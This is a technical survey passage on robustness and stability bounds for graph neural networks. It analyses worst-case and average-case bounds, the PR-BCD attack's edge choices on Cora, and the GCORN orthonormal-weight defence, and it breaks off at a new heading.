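Kenlay checked the theory on random graphs of 100 nodes and on two collections of protein graphs, altering 10% of the edges in several ways. He used a fixed smoothing filter rather than a trained GNN. The bound was tightest for rewiring and poor on graphs with a few large hubs, mostly because of the part that covers unchanged edges. Even a loose bound can evidently be a good guide to which edges matter. On hub-dominated graphs, an attack that tried to change the output as much as possible chose edges at low-degree nodes, while a strategy that kept the bound's row sums small chose edges at the hubs. On graphs whose nodes all had the same degree, the attack tended to add edges that shared nodes, while the other strategy spread its changes out.

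### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Applying the GIN and GCN theorems to the three-node path at several depths, with unit weights throughout, gives these figures.

| Layers | GIN: true change | GIN: bound | GCN: true change | GCN: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 0.198 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 10.39 | 0.165 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 39.7 | 187 | 0.170 | 5.39 |
| 8 | 1,671 | 30,304 | 0.170 | 10.8 |

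The GIN's bound is 1.2 times the true change with one layer and 18 times with eight. Adding up neighbours on the original path enlarges a typical vector by a factor of about 2.41 per layer, but the theorem uses a factor of 3. This overestimate of about a quarter is tolerable for one layer but becomes too large when it compounds over seven.

On a real graph, the overestimate per layer can be far larger, because the node with the most neighbours sets $d_{\max}$ for the whole graph. On Cora, $q=169$ when $\epsilon=0$. If the neighbours of Cora's best-connected document had no other links, that document and its neighbours could stretch a vector by a factor of only about 14, including each node's own contribution. With unit weights, the theorem's limit for deleting one edge from Cora is 338 times $\|X\|_F$ for two layers and about 19 million times $\|X\|_F$ for four.

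The weight matrices cause the same problem. The product of their norms is exact only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and there is no reason to expect this at every layer of a trained model. Ten repetitions of the pair $W_1, W_2$ described earlier would leave every vector unchanged, but the product of the norms would exceed one million. Taking norms also discards signs, so the bound adds up changes that cancel at a node and counts in full any change that $\max(0,\cdot)$ would remove.

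Normalised aggregation removes one source of exponential growth, and in the table the GCN's bound rises linearly with depth. The bound is still loose. The true change settles at about 0.170, so the bound is 16 times too high with two layers and 63 times too high with eight. (Constant features make the GCN look better here, since smoothing barely alters them.) The GCN's bound is smaller than the GIN's, but so are its outputs, so the smaller bound is not by itself a stronger guarantee. With two layers, the GIN's bound is 1.04 times the length of its original output vector and the GCN's is 1.56 times.

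The bound still depends on the weights, however the degrees are normalised. If each of a GCN's weight matrices has norm 2, eight layers multiply the bound by 256. Weight norms play a similar role in the bounds on average behaviour that Abbahaddou and colleagues prove for the GCN and the GIN. In a GAT, the attention weights around each node sum to one, but this is not enough to keep the bound small, because the total attention a node receives can be much more than one if many neighbours attend to it. The theorem therefore allows a stretch of $\sqrt{d_{\max}+1}$ at every layer, even before it accounts for changes in the attention weights.

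## When a stability bound says more than a trivial one

A stability bound can be correct but useless. If a model's outputs can never lie more than 100 apart, whatever graph it receives, a proof that deleting one edge changes the output by at most 500 adds nothing. Gany and colleagues therefore call a stability bound informative only if it is strictly smaller than their diameter bound, an upper limit on the distance between any two outputs of a model with fixed weights and features. Their recent preprint, whose proofs are short enough to check by hand, extends a paper submitted to ESANN 2027, a neural networks symposium that plans to announce its decisions on 22 January 2027.

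### The condition for a GIN

Keep the features and weights fixed and consider every graph on the same nodes whose degrees don't exceed $d_{\max}$. As in the stability theorem, layer $k$ of a GIN without biases multiplies the norm of its input by at most $\lambda_k q_k$, where $\lambda_k$ comes from the weights and $q_k$ from the largest degree. No output can therefore be longer than the product of these factors times $\|X\|_F$. Two outputs of that length are farthest apart when they point in opposite directions, so the diameter bound is

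$$U_{\text{diam}} = 2\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{L}\lambda_k q_k\Big)\|X\|_F.$$

The stability bound contains almost the same product. Each term of its sum leaves out one factor $q_t$, which amounts to dividing the full product by $q_t$:

$$U_{\text{stab}} = \delta\,\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{L}\lambda_k q_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{L}\frac{1}{q_t}\Big)\|X\|_F.$$

Here $\delta=\|A-\hat A\|_{op}$ is again the size of the perturbation. In the ratio of the two bounds, the weights and features cancel:

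$$r = \frac{U_{\text{stab}}}{U_{\text{diam}}} = \frac{\delta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\frac{1}{q_t}.$$

The stability bound is informative exactly when $r<1$. If $\epsilon=0$ at every layer, each $q_t$ equals $q=1+d_{\max}$ and the condition becomes

$$\delta < \frac{2q}{L}.$$

So the test is easier to pass on a graph with a high maximum degree, and harder with a deeper network or a larger perturbation. The size of the model's weights doesn't affect the result, because the weights multiply both bounds by the same factor.

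In the three-node path with one deleted edge, $\delta=1$, $q=3$ and $L=2$. The diameter bound is $2\times3^2\times\sqrt3\approx31.18$, and the stability bound is 10.39, one third as large. This ratio increases by $1/6$ with each extra layer, so the two bounds are equal at depth 6 and the stability bound stops being informative. At depth 8 the stability bound is 30,304, above the diameter bound of 22,728.

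The diameter bound is loose too. Only eight graphs exist on three labelled nodes, so we can find the true diameter of the two-layer model by trying them all. The graph with no edges gives $(1,1,1)$ and the triangle gives $(9,9,9)$. These two outputs are the farthest apart, and the distance between them, 13.86, is less than half the diameter bound.

A stricter comparison uses the model's output on the original graph, which is known once the model has been run. The perturbed output has norm at most $U_{\text{diam}}/2$, so the change is at most $\|H^{(L)}\|_F+U_{\text{diam}}/2$, which is 25.5 for the path. This limit is never below half the diameter bound, so a stability bound with $r<0.5$ is always tighter. A stability bound with $r$ between 0.5 and 1 counts as informative but may still be looser than this equally simple limit.

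### Results on Cora and MUTAG

Gany and colleagues computed the ratio for GINs with 2, 4 and 8 layers on two datasets with very different degrees. For Cora, $q=169$. MUTAG consists of small molecules in which no atom has more than three neighbours, so $q=4$. They treated 20 MUTAG test molecules as one graph with 20 separate parts and compared the bounds on the atoms' vectors before the readout.

They deleted 10% of the edges in four ways. The first picked edges at random, and the second picked them inside dense cores, where every node has many neighbours also in the core. The third removed the edges with the highest betweenness, which lie on the most shortest paths between nodes. The fourth used PR-BCD, an attack that chooses edges to lower a model's accuracy. They also deleted 50% of the edges by betweenness. The values of $\delta$ are averages over three random seeds.

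| Dataset and deletion | $\delta$ | $r$, 2 layers | $r$, 4 layers | $r$, 8 layers | First uninformative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random 10% | 4.23 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 80 |
| Cora, PR-BCD 10% | 3.77 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 90 |
| Cora, dense cores 10% | 9.20 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.218 | 37 |
| Cora, betweenness 10% | 7.50 | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.178 | 46 |
| Cora, betweenness 50% | 12.92 | 0.076 | 0.153 | 0.306 | 27 |
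| MUTAG, random 10% | 1.27 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 7 |
| MUTAG, PR-BCD 10% | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 6 |
| MUTAG, dense cores 10% | 1.55 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.55 | 6 |
| MUTAG, betweenness 10% | 1.66 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 5 |
| MUTAG, betweenness 50% | 2.44 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 2.44 | 4 |

On Cora, the ratio never exceeds 0.31, and the bound remains informative at depths far greater than those of most GNNs. On MUTAG, the bound is uninformative at depth 8 for every strategy, and for the 50% deletion it is already uninformative at depth 4. The stricter comparison above makes little difference on Cora, but on MUTAG only the 10% deletions at depth 2 are certain to pass it.

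Much of this table follows from the condition without any experiment. Altering even one edge makes $\delta$ at least 1, so no stability bound of this form can be informative once $L\ge 2q$. For MUTAG's maximum degree, that happens at depth 8. When edges are only deleted, the deleted edges form a graph whose degrees are at most $d_{\max}$, so $\delta\le d_{\max}<q$. A two-layer GIN therefore meets the condition under any deletion, even one that removes every edge. Deleting 10% of Cora's edges removes about 543 of them, which limits $\delta$ to $\sqrt{2\times543}\approx33$ wherever they lie. The threshold at depth 8 is 42, so any choice of those edges would meet the condition. The experiment adds the size of the ratios and shows how much they depend on where the edges are.

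### Why the attack had the smallest norm on Cora

PR-BCD was the only strategy designed to do damage, but on Cora it produced the smallest $\delta$. The operator norm explains why this can happen. When a perturbation only deletes edges, $\delta$ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph formed by the deleted edges. If $D$ is the largest number of deletions at any one node, a standard result that Krivelevich and Sudakov, in *The largest eigenvalue of sparse random graphs*, include among their preliminaries gives

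$$\sqrt{D}\le\delta\le D.$$

Deletions that all meet at one node reach the lower limit. If the deleted edges form several separate clusters, only the cluster with the largest eigenvalue affects the norm. The norm therefore measures how concentrated the deletions are, so hundreds of scattered deletions can have a smaller norm than a few dozen around one node.

Random deletion removes about 17 of the 168 links of Cora's best-connected document, which by itself implies a $\delta$ of about 4.1. The measured average is 4.23. PR-BCD's average of 3.77 implies that no document lost more than about 14 links in a typical run, so the attack took fewer links from the best-connected document than random deletion did. The 50% betweenness deletion, at the other end of the table, has a $\delta$ of 12.92, close to the 12.96 that would result from deleting all 168 of that document's links and nothing else.

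The attack probably avoided the hub because deleting links there is an inefficient use of its budget. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, designed PR-BCD with a budget that counts edges, so a large operator norm gives it no advantage. For attacks on a whole graph, they recommend loss functions that favour nodes close to the decision boundary, whose labels are easiest to change. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that high-degree nodes are typically harder to attack because they have more neighbours to draw on. Deleting a few links at each of many poorly connected nodes should therefore reduce a model's accuracy more than deleting the same total number at one hub. On MUTAG, which has no hubs, PR-BCD's $\delta$ was slightly larger than that of random deletion.

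A perturbation with a small norm can still do serious damage. With a budget of 10% of the edges, Geisler and colleagues reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora ML, a related citation dataset, from 0.827 to 0.645. Their attack could add edges as well as delete them, so the deletions that Gany and colleagues tested may have done less harm. Even so, $\delta$ is a poor way to rank perturbations by harm. The stability bound for deletions in Cora's dense cores is 2.4 times the bound for PR-BCD, although only PR-BCD selects edges for their effect on predictions.

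### Why the GAT bound always fails

A GAT's diameter bound doesn't depend on degrees. No node's output vector can be longer than $b_{L+1}$, the stability theorem's limit on row length carried through all $L$ layers. With $n$ nodes,

$$U_{\text{diam}} = 2\sqrt n\,b_{L+1}.$$

The stability bound is a sum over layers, and its last term already reaches this limit. That term is $\|A-\hat A\|_F\,\gamma_L$, where $\gamma_L=\sqrt{2n}\,w_Lb_L=\sqrt{2n}\,b_{L+1}$. Altering even one edge makes $\|A-\hat A\|_F$ at least $\sqrt2$, so

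$$\|A-\hat A\|_F\,\gamma_L \;\ge\; \sqrt2\times\sqrt{2n}\,b_{L+1} = U_{\text{diam}}.$$

The other terms can only add to this. The stability bound equals the diameter bound when one edge changes in a one-layer GAT and is larger in every other case. On the three-node path with two layers, the stability bound is 16.8 and the diameter bound is 3.46.

The bound's failure doesn't prove that GATs are fragile. On the path, the true change was zero. A cruder argument also gives a better bound than the theorem does. Changing an edge in a one-layer GAT affects only the two nodes at its ends, because every other node still averages the same vectors with the same weights. Each of these two outputs can move by at most $2b_2$, so the total change is at most $2\sqrt2\,b_2$. For a graph with Cora's 2,708 nodes, this is less than 3% of the diameter bound.

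The same reasoning works for deeper networks whenever a change cannot affect some of the nodes. If it can affect only $m$ nodes, the output moves by at most $2\sqrt m\,b_{L+1}$. For example, if we delete a link between Cora's best-connected document and a document with no other links, 169 outputs of a two-layer GAT can change. The output therefore moves by at most $26\,b_3$, compared with a diameter bound of $104\,b_3$. With unit weights, unit-length feature rows and attention vectors of length 1, the theorem's bound for the same deletion is 492 times the diameter bound.

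An informative stability bound also doesn't show that GINs are more robust. For two-layer models with unit weights on Cora, with every document's feature row scaled to length 1, the GIN's informative stability bound for one deleted edge is about 17,600. The GAT's diameter bound, which covers every possible graph on those nodes, is 104.

### Counting the attention that moves

Gany and colleagues propose to repair the bound with their refined limit, which depends on the shares of node $v$'s attention that its lost neighbours had ($r_v$) and its new ones receive ($u_v$). With node vectors held fixed, the change in the attention matrix is then at most

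$$\sqrt{2\sum_v \max(r_v,u_v)^2}$$

in Frobenius norm, where the theorem has $\sqrt2\,\|A-\hat A\|_F$.

Substituting this into the one-layer bound and dividing by the diameter bound gives the ratio $\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_v\max(r_v,u_v)^2}$. For a single deleted edge, the sum has only two nonzero terms. Both are below 1 because every node also puts some attention weight on itself, so the ratio is below 1 and the new bound is always informative. On the three-node path, node 2 put a third of its attention weight on node 3, and node 3 put half of its weight on node 2, so the ratio is 0.42. If each end of a deleted edge put 2% of its weight on the other, the ratio would be 0.02.

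With more layers, the refinement solves only part of the problem. It does not reduce the factor by which a later layer can enlarge a change. That factor is about 491 in the earlier Cora-sized example, mostly because of shifting attention scores. If a two-layer GAT in that example loses an edge carrying 2% of the attention at both ends, the ratio is almost 10. The bound would become informative only if the edge carried about 0.2% or less. A useful bound for deep GATs therefore also needs a sharper treatment of shifting scores. Gany and colleagues describe the refinement as a first step, and multiple attention heads would require further analysis.

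The trained model gives the shares for deleted edges, but the shares for added edges depend on the perturbed graph. A guarantee in advance therefore requires finding the largest shares that any allowed set of changes could involve.

### What passing the test leaves open

The test compares two worst-case bounds, and a high maximum degree increases both. The diameter bound grows faster because it has a factor of $q$ for every layer, while each term of the stability bound has one fewer. Raising the maximum degree can therefore turn a failure into a pass, even though it loosens both bounds. Suppose the MUTAG batch also contained a separate component with one node of degree 10. This node cannot affect the molecules' outputs, but it raises $q$ from 4 to 11. The threshold at depth 8 then rises from 1 to 2.75, and all five MUTAG deletions pass, although the factor $q^{L-1}$ in the stability bound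 is about 1,200 times larger.

This makes the ratio unsuitable for comparing the robustness of two graphs or two models. Cora's ratios are much lower than MUTAG's largely because Cora has one document with 168 neighbours, and that document also makes Cora's stability bound enormous. The test is still useful for the narrower purpose of identifying bounds that nobody should report as evidence of robustness. Gany and colleagues suggest publishing every stability bound with the diameter bound it has to improve on.

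An informative bound can still be too large to guarantee any label. It guarantees a node's label only if $\sqrt2$ times the bound is smaller than the node's margin. For one deleted link, the two-layer GIN on Cora easily passes the informativeness test, with a ratio of 0.006, but its stability bound of about 17,600 guarantees a label only if the margin exceeds 24,900. Suppose a document has four neighbours, each of which also has four neighbours. In the first layer, the document and its neighbours each get a vector that is the sum of five vectors of length 1. The document's scores come from the sum of those five results, so its score vector has length at most 25. Its margin is therefore at most $\sqrt2\times25\approx35$, far below the 24,900 required. Rescaling the weights would not help, because without biases it changes the stability bound and the limit on the margin by the same factor.

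## Bounds on average behaviour

A worst-case bound has to cover the most damaging change to the most sensitive input, however unlikely that combination is. Bounds on average behaviour aim at more typical cases, but they depend on what we average over. For the two-layer GIN on the three-node path from earlier, deleting either edge changes the output by 5.10, and adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 changes it by 6, so the average over all one-edge perturbations is 5.40. We could instead fix the perturbation as the deletion of the edge between nodes 2 and 3 and average over node features. If each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the root mean square change is 3.08. We could also average over data samples by measuring the model's error on many labelled graphs and asking how well the result carries over to new ones.

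### Expected vulnerability

Abbahaddou and colleagues propose a measure, expected vulnerability, that is meant to average over perturbations. Their distance $d^{\alpha,\beta}$ combines edge and feature changes, and a budget $\rho$ limits how large it can be. Let $D=\|f(G)-f(\hat G)\|$ be the change in the output and $\tau>0$ a threshold. The expected vulnerability is the probability that a perturbation within the budget gives $D>\tau$. A model is robust at level $\gamma$ if its expected vulnerability is at most $\gamma$.

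This definition has two possible meanings:

$$V_{\text{some}} = \Pr_{G}\big[\text{some } \hat G \text{ within the budget has } D>\tau\big], \qquad V_{\text{avg}} = \Pr_{G,\hat G}\big[D>\tau\big].$$

In $V_{\text{some}}$, only the original graph is random, and one harmful perturbation is enough to count that graph as vulnerable. In $V_{\text{avg}}$, the perturbation is random too. If 10 of a graph's 1,000 allowed perturbations move the output past the threshold, then $V_{\text{some}}$ is 1 and $V_{\text{avg}}$ is 0.01 for that graph.

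The formal definition in the paper reads more naturally as $V_{\text{some}}$, but the sampling algorithm meant to estimate it draws perturbations uniformly and therefore estimates $V_{\text{avg}}$. This difference affects a lemma according to which a model with low expected vulnerability is also robust in the worst case. The proof is that the worst-case perturbations are a subset of all allowed ones, so the vulnerability on the subset can't be higher. This holds for $V_{\text{some}}$, because a success within the subset is also a success within the whole set, but not for $V_{\text{avg}}$. In the example, considering only the 10 harmful perturbations raises $V_{\text{avg}}$ from 0.01 to 1. The lemma therefore needs $V_{\text{some}}$, and a low sampled vulnerability is no evidence of worst-case robustness.

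### The theorems for GCNs and GINs

For a GCN with $L$ layers whose features change, Abbahaddou and colleagues give the level

$$\gamma = \frac{\rho}{\tau}\;\hat w_G \prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W^{(i)}\|_\infty .$$

Here $D$ is the change at the node that changes most. The norm $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $W$, and it limits how much the matrix can enlarge the largest entry of a vector. A related version measures the total change over all nodes.

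The factor $\hat w_G$ describes the graph. For each node $u$, take every walk of $L$ steps that starts there, staying put included, and give each step from $v$ to $w$ the GCN's weight $1/\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_w+1)}$. Multiply the weights along each walk and add up the products to get $\hat w_u$. The largest of these sums is $\hat w_G$. Equivalently, $\hat w_u$ is the amount by which $u$'s output would rise in a linear GCN with unit weights if every node's feature rose by one. With two layers on the three-node path it is 1.12 for the middle node and 0.92 for the ends. (The paper gives the walk length as $L-1$, which is right only if it counts the nodes between the two ends. Even one layer needs walks of one step.)

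Abbahaddou and colleagues infer from this factor that feature attacks are harder on sparse graphs, which have fewer walks, but the weights also shrink as the degrees grow. If all nodes have the same degree, $\hat w_u$ is exactly 1 at any depth, whether the graph is a sparse ring or a complete graph. Unequal degrees raise it. One can show that $\hat w_u \le \sqrt{(d_u+1)/(d_{\min}+1)}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree, so $\hat w_G$ is at most 9.2 on Cora if every document has at least one link. This is much smaller than the GIN's factor of 169 per layer in the earlier stability bound.

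For structural attacks on a GCN, with $P=\prod_i\|W^{(i)}\|_2$ for the product of the operator norms, the level is

$$\gamma = \frac{\rho}{\tau}\,\|X\|_2\,P\,(1+LP).$$

The budget now limits the change in the normalised adjacency matrix, not the number of edges changed. The factor $\|X\|_2$ tends to grow with the number of nodes, which Abbahaddou and colleagues take to mean that larger graphs offer more targets. The last factor, $P(1+LP)$, is larger than necessary. Adding up the changes layer by layer, as Kenlay and colleagues do, gives $LP$ instead. For two layers whose weight matrices both have norm 2, this reduces the factor from 36 to 8. The published proof also assumes that the weight norms after the first layer are at least 1, which the theorem doesn't state.

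The theorem for feature attacks on a GIN is weaker still:

$$\gamma = \frac1\tau\,(B\,L\,d_{\max}+\rho)\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W^{(i)}\|_\infty .$$

In the theorem, $B$ limits the size of the input features, but the proof needs it to limit the node vectors at every layer. Also, $\gamma$ stays positive when the budget $\rho$ is zero, even though the output can't change if the input doesn't. This is because the proof replaces the change in a node's neighbours with $B$ times the node's degree, which limits the neighbours' total size, however little they changed. With $B=1$, two layers and Cora's largest degree of 168, the bracket is 336.01 for a budget of 0.01 and 337 for a budget of 1.

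This bound also fails a version of the diameter test. If no node vector is longer than $B$, two outputs at a node can be at most $2B$ apart. With weight norms of at least 1, the theorem's bound is at least $BLd_{\max}$, so it is no smaller than $2B$ for any two-layer GIN on a graph with an edge. The simpler feature bound from the layer-by-layer argument, $\left(\prod_k\lambda_kq_k\right)\|X-\hat X\|_F$, does go to zero with the perturbation.

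### Why the theorems are not averages

The proofs of all three theorems introduce the probability in the last step. For the GCN, they first show that $D\le C\rho$ for *every* allowed perturbation, where $C$ combines the factors for the weights and the graph. They then apply Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity exceeds $\tau$ with probability at most its mean divided by $\tau$. Since $D$ is never more than $C\rho$, its mean isn't either, so $\gamma=C\rho/\tau$.

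But once we know the maximum, we no longer need Markov's inequality. If $C\rho\le\tau$, no allowed perturbation moves the output past the threshold, so the vulnerability is exactly zero under either meaning. A value such as $\gamma=0.3$ therefore means that the risk is zero, not 30%. If $C\rho>\tau$, then $\gamma$ is greater than 1, which doesn't restrict a probability.

The theorems are therefore worst-case stability bounds in a different notation. They imply that the output cannot change by more than $\tau$ for any budget up to $\tau/C$, which is a useful statement and stronger than the published one. They do not indicate how often a larger budget does harm, because the proofs do not depend on how the perturbations are distributed.

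A bound on average behaviour can be slightly more useful for a collection of graphs, because $C$ differs from graph to graph. Suppose $C\rho$ is $0.2\tau$ for 90% of the graphs and $3\tau$ for the rest. Averaging $\gamma$ over the collection gives an upper bound of 0.48 on the vulnerability. The fraction of graphs for which $C\rho$ exceeds $\tau$, here 0.10, is also a valid upper bound, and it is never larger than the average of $\gamma$.

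Abbahaddou and colleagues say their experiment on Cora, with a budget of 0.1 and 100 samples, confirms that the GCN bound is tight. The experiment can't confirm this, because the quantity that $\gamma$ bounds is zero wherever $\gamma$ is below 1, and both curves would fall towards zero as the threshold rises even if the bound were poor. The experiment also compares two different distances, because $\gamma$ there limits the change at a single node while the estimate uses a norm of the whole output matrix.

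### GCORN

All these bounds contain a product of weight norms, and Abbahaddou and colleagues use this to design a more robust GCN. Their Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network (GCORN) pushes each weight matrix towards an orthonormal one, whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying two feature vectors by such a matrix never increases the distance between them.

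To get there, the model first divides $W$ by its operator norm and then repeats the step

$$W \leftarrow W\Big(I+\tfrac12\big(I-W^\top W\big)\Big).$$

This replaces each singular value $s$ of $W$ (the factors by which it stretches along its main directions) with $s(3-s^2)/2$. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The calculation runs in every forward pass during training, so the model learns weights that work well after the correction. The computation it adds depends on the width of the layers, not the size of the graph. Training took 4.8 seconds on Cora, compared with 2.8 for a GCN, and 78.4 seconds on the larger citation network OGBN-Arxiv, compared with 77.8 for a GCN.

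Shrinking the weights would also lower $\gamma$, but this would not help, because without biases the margins shrink by the same factor. Orthonormal weights limit the largest singular value and keep the smallest from getting close to zero, so a layer is less likely to discard information that the classes depend on.

The feature theorem supports the use of orthonormal weights less directly than the paper suggests. Orthonormality sets the operator norm to 1, but the theorem uses $\|W\|_\infty$, which can be as high as 4 for an orthonormal $16\times16$ matrix (16 is the hidden width in most of the experiments). The argument works better in the Frobenius norm. Neither orthonormal weights nor normalised aggregation can increase that norm, so a feature perturbation can't grow as it passes through orthonormal GCN layers. The tested models then pass the result to an MLP, which the theorem doesn't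 cover.

GCORN did well in experiments, whatever the status of the theorem. Abbahaddou and colleagues used two-layer models to compare it with a plain GCN and several defences, on five datasets for feature attacks and four for structural attacks. The feature attacks were random noise, a gradient-based attack called PGD, and Nettack, which targets individual nodes. The structural attacks altered 10% of the edges. They were a version of PGD; Mettack, which follows gradients through the training process; and DICE, which removes edges within groups and adds edges between them. The table gives some of the accuracies under attack, in percent, including every case in which another defence did better than GCORN.

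| Attack | Dataset | GCN | GCORN | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature noise, stronger setting | Cora | 41.7 | 57.6 | 55.3 (Parseval) |
| Feature noise, stronger setting | CiteSeer | 38.2 | 57.3 | 51.2 (Parseval) |
| PGD on features | Cora | 54.1 | 71.1 | 68.6 (Parseval) |
| PGD on features | OGBN-Arxiv | 67.5 | 68.1 | 67.6 (Parseval) |
| Nettack on features | PubMed | 60.0 | 70.8 | 71.7 (RobustGCN) |
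| Nettack on features | OGBN-Arxiv | 49.2 | 55.8 | 56.7 (AirGNN) |
| Mettack on edges | Cora | 73.0 | 77.3 | 75.4 (GCN-Jaccard) |
| Mettack on edges | PubMed | 60.7 | 71.8 | 84.8 (GNNGuard) |
| PGD on edges | PubMed | 75.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 (GNNGuard) |
| DICE on edges | Cora | 74.9 | 78.9 | 79.7 (Parseval) |
| DICE on edges | PubMed | 79.4 | 78.1 | 79.8 (RobustGCN) |

GCORN had the highest accuracy in 18 of 20 feature comparisons and lost the other two by small margins. Nettack attacked 40 chosen nodes, so a gap of 0.9 points is less than half a node on average. Without an attack, GCORN was almost as accurate as the GCN, at least on Cora, where it reached 78.8% and the GCN 79.2%.

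The weight-control method came first in 8 of 12 comparisons under structural attacks but lost all three on PubMed. It was far behind GNNGuard, a defence that prunes edges, under two of those attacks, and it did worse than an undefended GCN under DICE. Controlling the weights leaves the false edges in place, so it's not surprising that a method that removes them can do much better.

In the feature experiments, Parseval regularisation often comes closest to matching GCORN's results. It penalises weights that are far from orthonormal during training, so its strong results support the general idea that keeping weights close to orthonormal improves robustness. The theorem can't explain GCORN's remaining lead, because both methods push the weights towards the same norms.

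The same change to the weights helped GINs in all nine feature comparisons. On CiteSeer under PGD, for example, it raised accuracy from 44.1% to 58.3%. It also helped in graph classification, where accuracy under PGD on the protein dataset PROTEINS was 65.4% with GCORN and 56.7% with a GCN.

In another experiment, Abbahaddou and colleagues combined Mettack with feature noise, and GCORN was the most accurate model on all four datasets. These results are hard to interpret because the GCN kept 76.7% accuracy on Cora under the combined attack, although noise alone had reduced it to 41.7% with a scaling parameter one fifth as large. The two experiments must differ in some way the paper doesn't explain. The altered edges also came from an attack on a separate GCN, so they weren't chosen to fool GCORN.

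### Averaging over node features

A real average requires a distribution. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a distribution over the features, fixing the perturbation and treating each column of $X$ as a random signal. In Cora, a column records which documents contain a given word. The analysis requires only the distribution's second-moment matrix $K$, where $K_{uv}$ is the average product of the values at nodes $u$ and $v$.

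Let $E=g(S)-g(\hat S)$ be the change that the perturbation causes in a graph filter. For a signal $x$, the squared change in the filter's output is

$$\|Ex\|^2=\sum_{i,j}x_i x_j\,(E^\top E)_{ij}.$$

Averaging replaces each product $x_ix_j$ with $K_{ij}$, which gives the expected embedding perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ex\|^2=\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,(E^\top E)_{ij}=\langle K,\,E^\top E\rangle .$$

This is an exact formula and not a bound. It holds for any distribution with finite second moments, however large the perturbation.

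Suppose we delete both edges of the three-node path and the filter is the adjacency matrix. The outputs at nodes 1 and 3 each lose the value of node 2, and the output at node 2 loses the sum of the other two values. If each node's mean squared value is 1, the formula gives an expected squared change of $4+2K_{13}$. For this graph and these deletions, the change is therefore 6 if nodes 1 and 3 always have equal values, 4 if their values are independent with mean zero, and 2 if their values are always opposite.

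Edge changes at the same node can reinforce or cancel each other, depending on how the features of the nodes at their other ends are related. Two deletions reinforce each other when those features tend to agree, and a deletion and an addition do so when they tend to differ. This helps explain why DICE succeeds on graphs with communities. If features agree within a community and differ between communities, then deleting a node's edge inside its own community and adding one to another community will reinforce each other.

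For filters that use the Laplacian, Zhang and colleagues claim that two changes of the same type at a node always reinforce each other. Their argument applies the triangle inequality to the mean squared difference between two nodes' values, but squared distances don't satisfy that inequality. For example, if a node has value 0 and two others have values $-1$ and $1$, deleting its edges to both gives a squared change of 2, while deleting one edge and adding the other gives 6.

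### Average and worst case compared

For signals of length 1, the worst-case squared change is $\|E\|_{op}^2$. If every direction is equally likely, the average is $\|E\|_F^2/n$. Flipping one edge in a graph of Cora's size, with the adjacency matrix as the filter, gives a worst case of 1 and an average of $2/2708$, or 0.0007. The average is much smaller because the flip affects only two nodes, and most signals have little of their length there. A signal concentrated on those two nodes reaches the worst case. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that the two measures are furthest apart when $E$ has low rank, as it does when a few edges change in a simple filter.

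Markov's inequality gives a useful bound here because it starts from a true mean. On a graph with 100 nodes, the average squared change from one flipped edge is 0.02, so the probability that the change itself is 0.5 or more is at most $0.02/0.25=8\%$. A worst-case bound gives no guarantee at that threshold, since some signals change by 1. Expected vulnerability was meant to provide this kind of probability bound, although here the signal is random instead of the perturbation.

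How far the average applies to a real dataset depends on $K$. For Cora, Zhang and colleagues calculate $K$ from the graph's own feature matrix $X$, so $\langle K,E^\top E\rangle$ is, up to a constant factor, $\|EX\|_F^2$, the actual squared change in the filtered features of that one graph. This change is a better guide to damage than the operator norm because it uses the real features, but it doesn't describe features the graph might have had. Treating the columns of $X$ as independent draws from one distribution is also questionable, because each column represents a word and some words are far more common than others.

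### Several layers

With nonlinear layers the exact formula no longer applies, and Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound. Let $F$ be the number of columns in $X$, $C$ a limit on the operator norm of the filter before and after the perturbation, and $P$ again the product of the weight norms. For activation functions such as $\max(0,\cdot)$, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H^{(L)}-\hat H^{(L)}\|_F^2\;\le\;F\,C^{2L-2}P^2\Big((L-1)\,\|E\|_{op}^2\operatorname{tr}K+\langle K,E^\top E\rangle\Big),$$

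where $\operatorname{tr}K$ is the mean squared length of a signal.

The theorem is false as stated. Its proof splits the change at each layer into a new part and a part carried forward, and assumes that the square of their sum is at most the sum of their squares. This omits the cross term, which is positive when the two parts point the same way. A graph with two nodes and no edge gives a counterexample. Suppose the filter is $I+A$, there are two layers with unit weights, and both nodes have the feature $1/\sqrt2$. Adding the edge doubles every value at each layer, so each node's output goes from $1/\sqrt2$ to $4/\sqrt2$. The squared change, summed over both nodes, is 9, but the theorem's bound is 8 when $C=2$ and all other quantities equal 1.

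The repair is simple. Adding lengths first and squaring afterwards gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H^{(L)}-\hat H^{(L)}\|_F^2\;\le\;F\,C^{2L-2}P^2\Big((L-1)\,\|E\|_{op}\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}K}+\sqrt{\langle K,E^\top E\rangle}\Big)^2,$$

which is 16 in the example.

The corrected bound is still never worse than the corresponding worst-case bound, which has $L\,\|E\|_{op}\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}K}$ inside the bracket. But knowing the features improves only the first layer's term, because the other $L-1$ terms still use operator norms. Taking square roots gives a bound on the root mean square change, which knowing the features can reduce by at most half for two layers and a fifth for five.

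### Attacks based on the average

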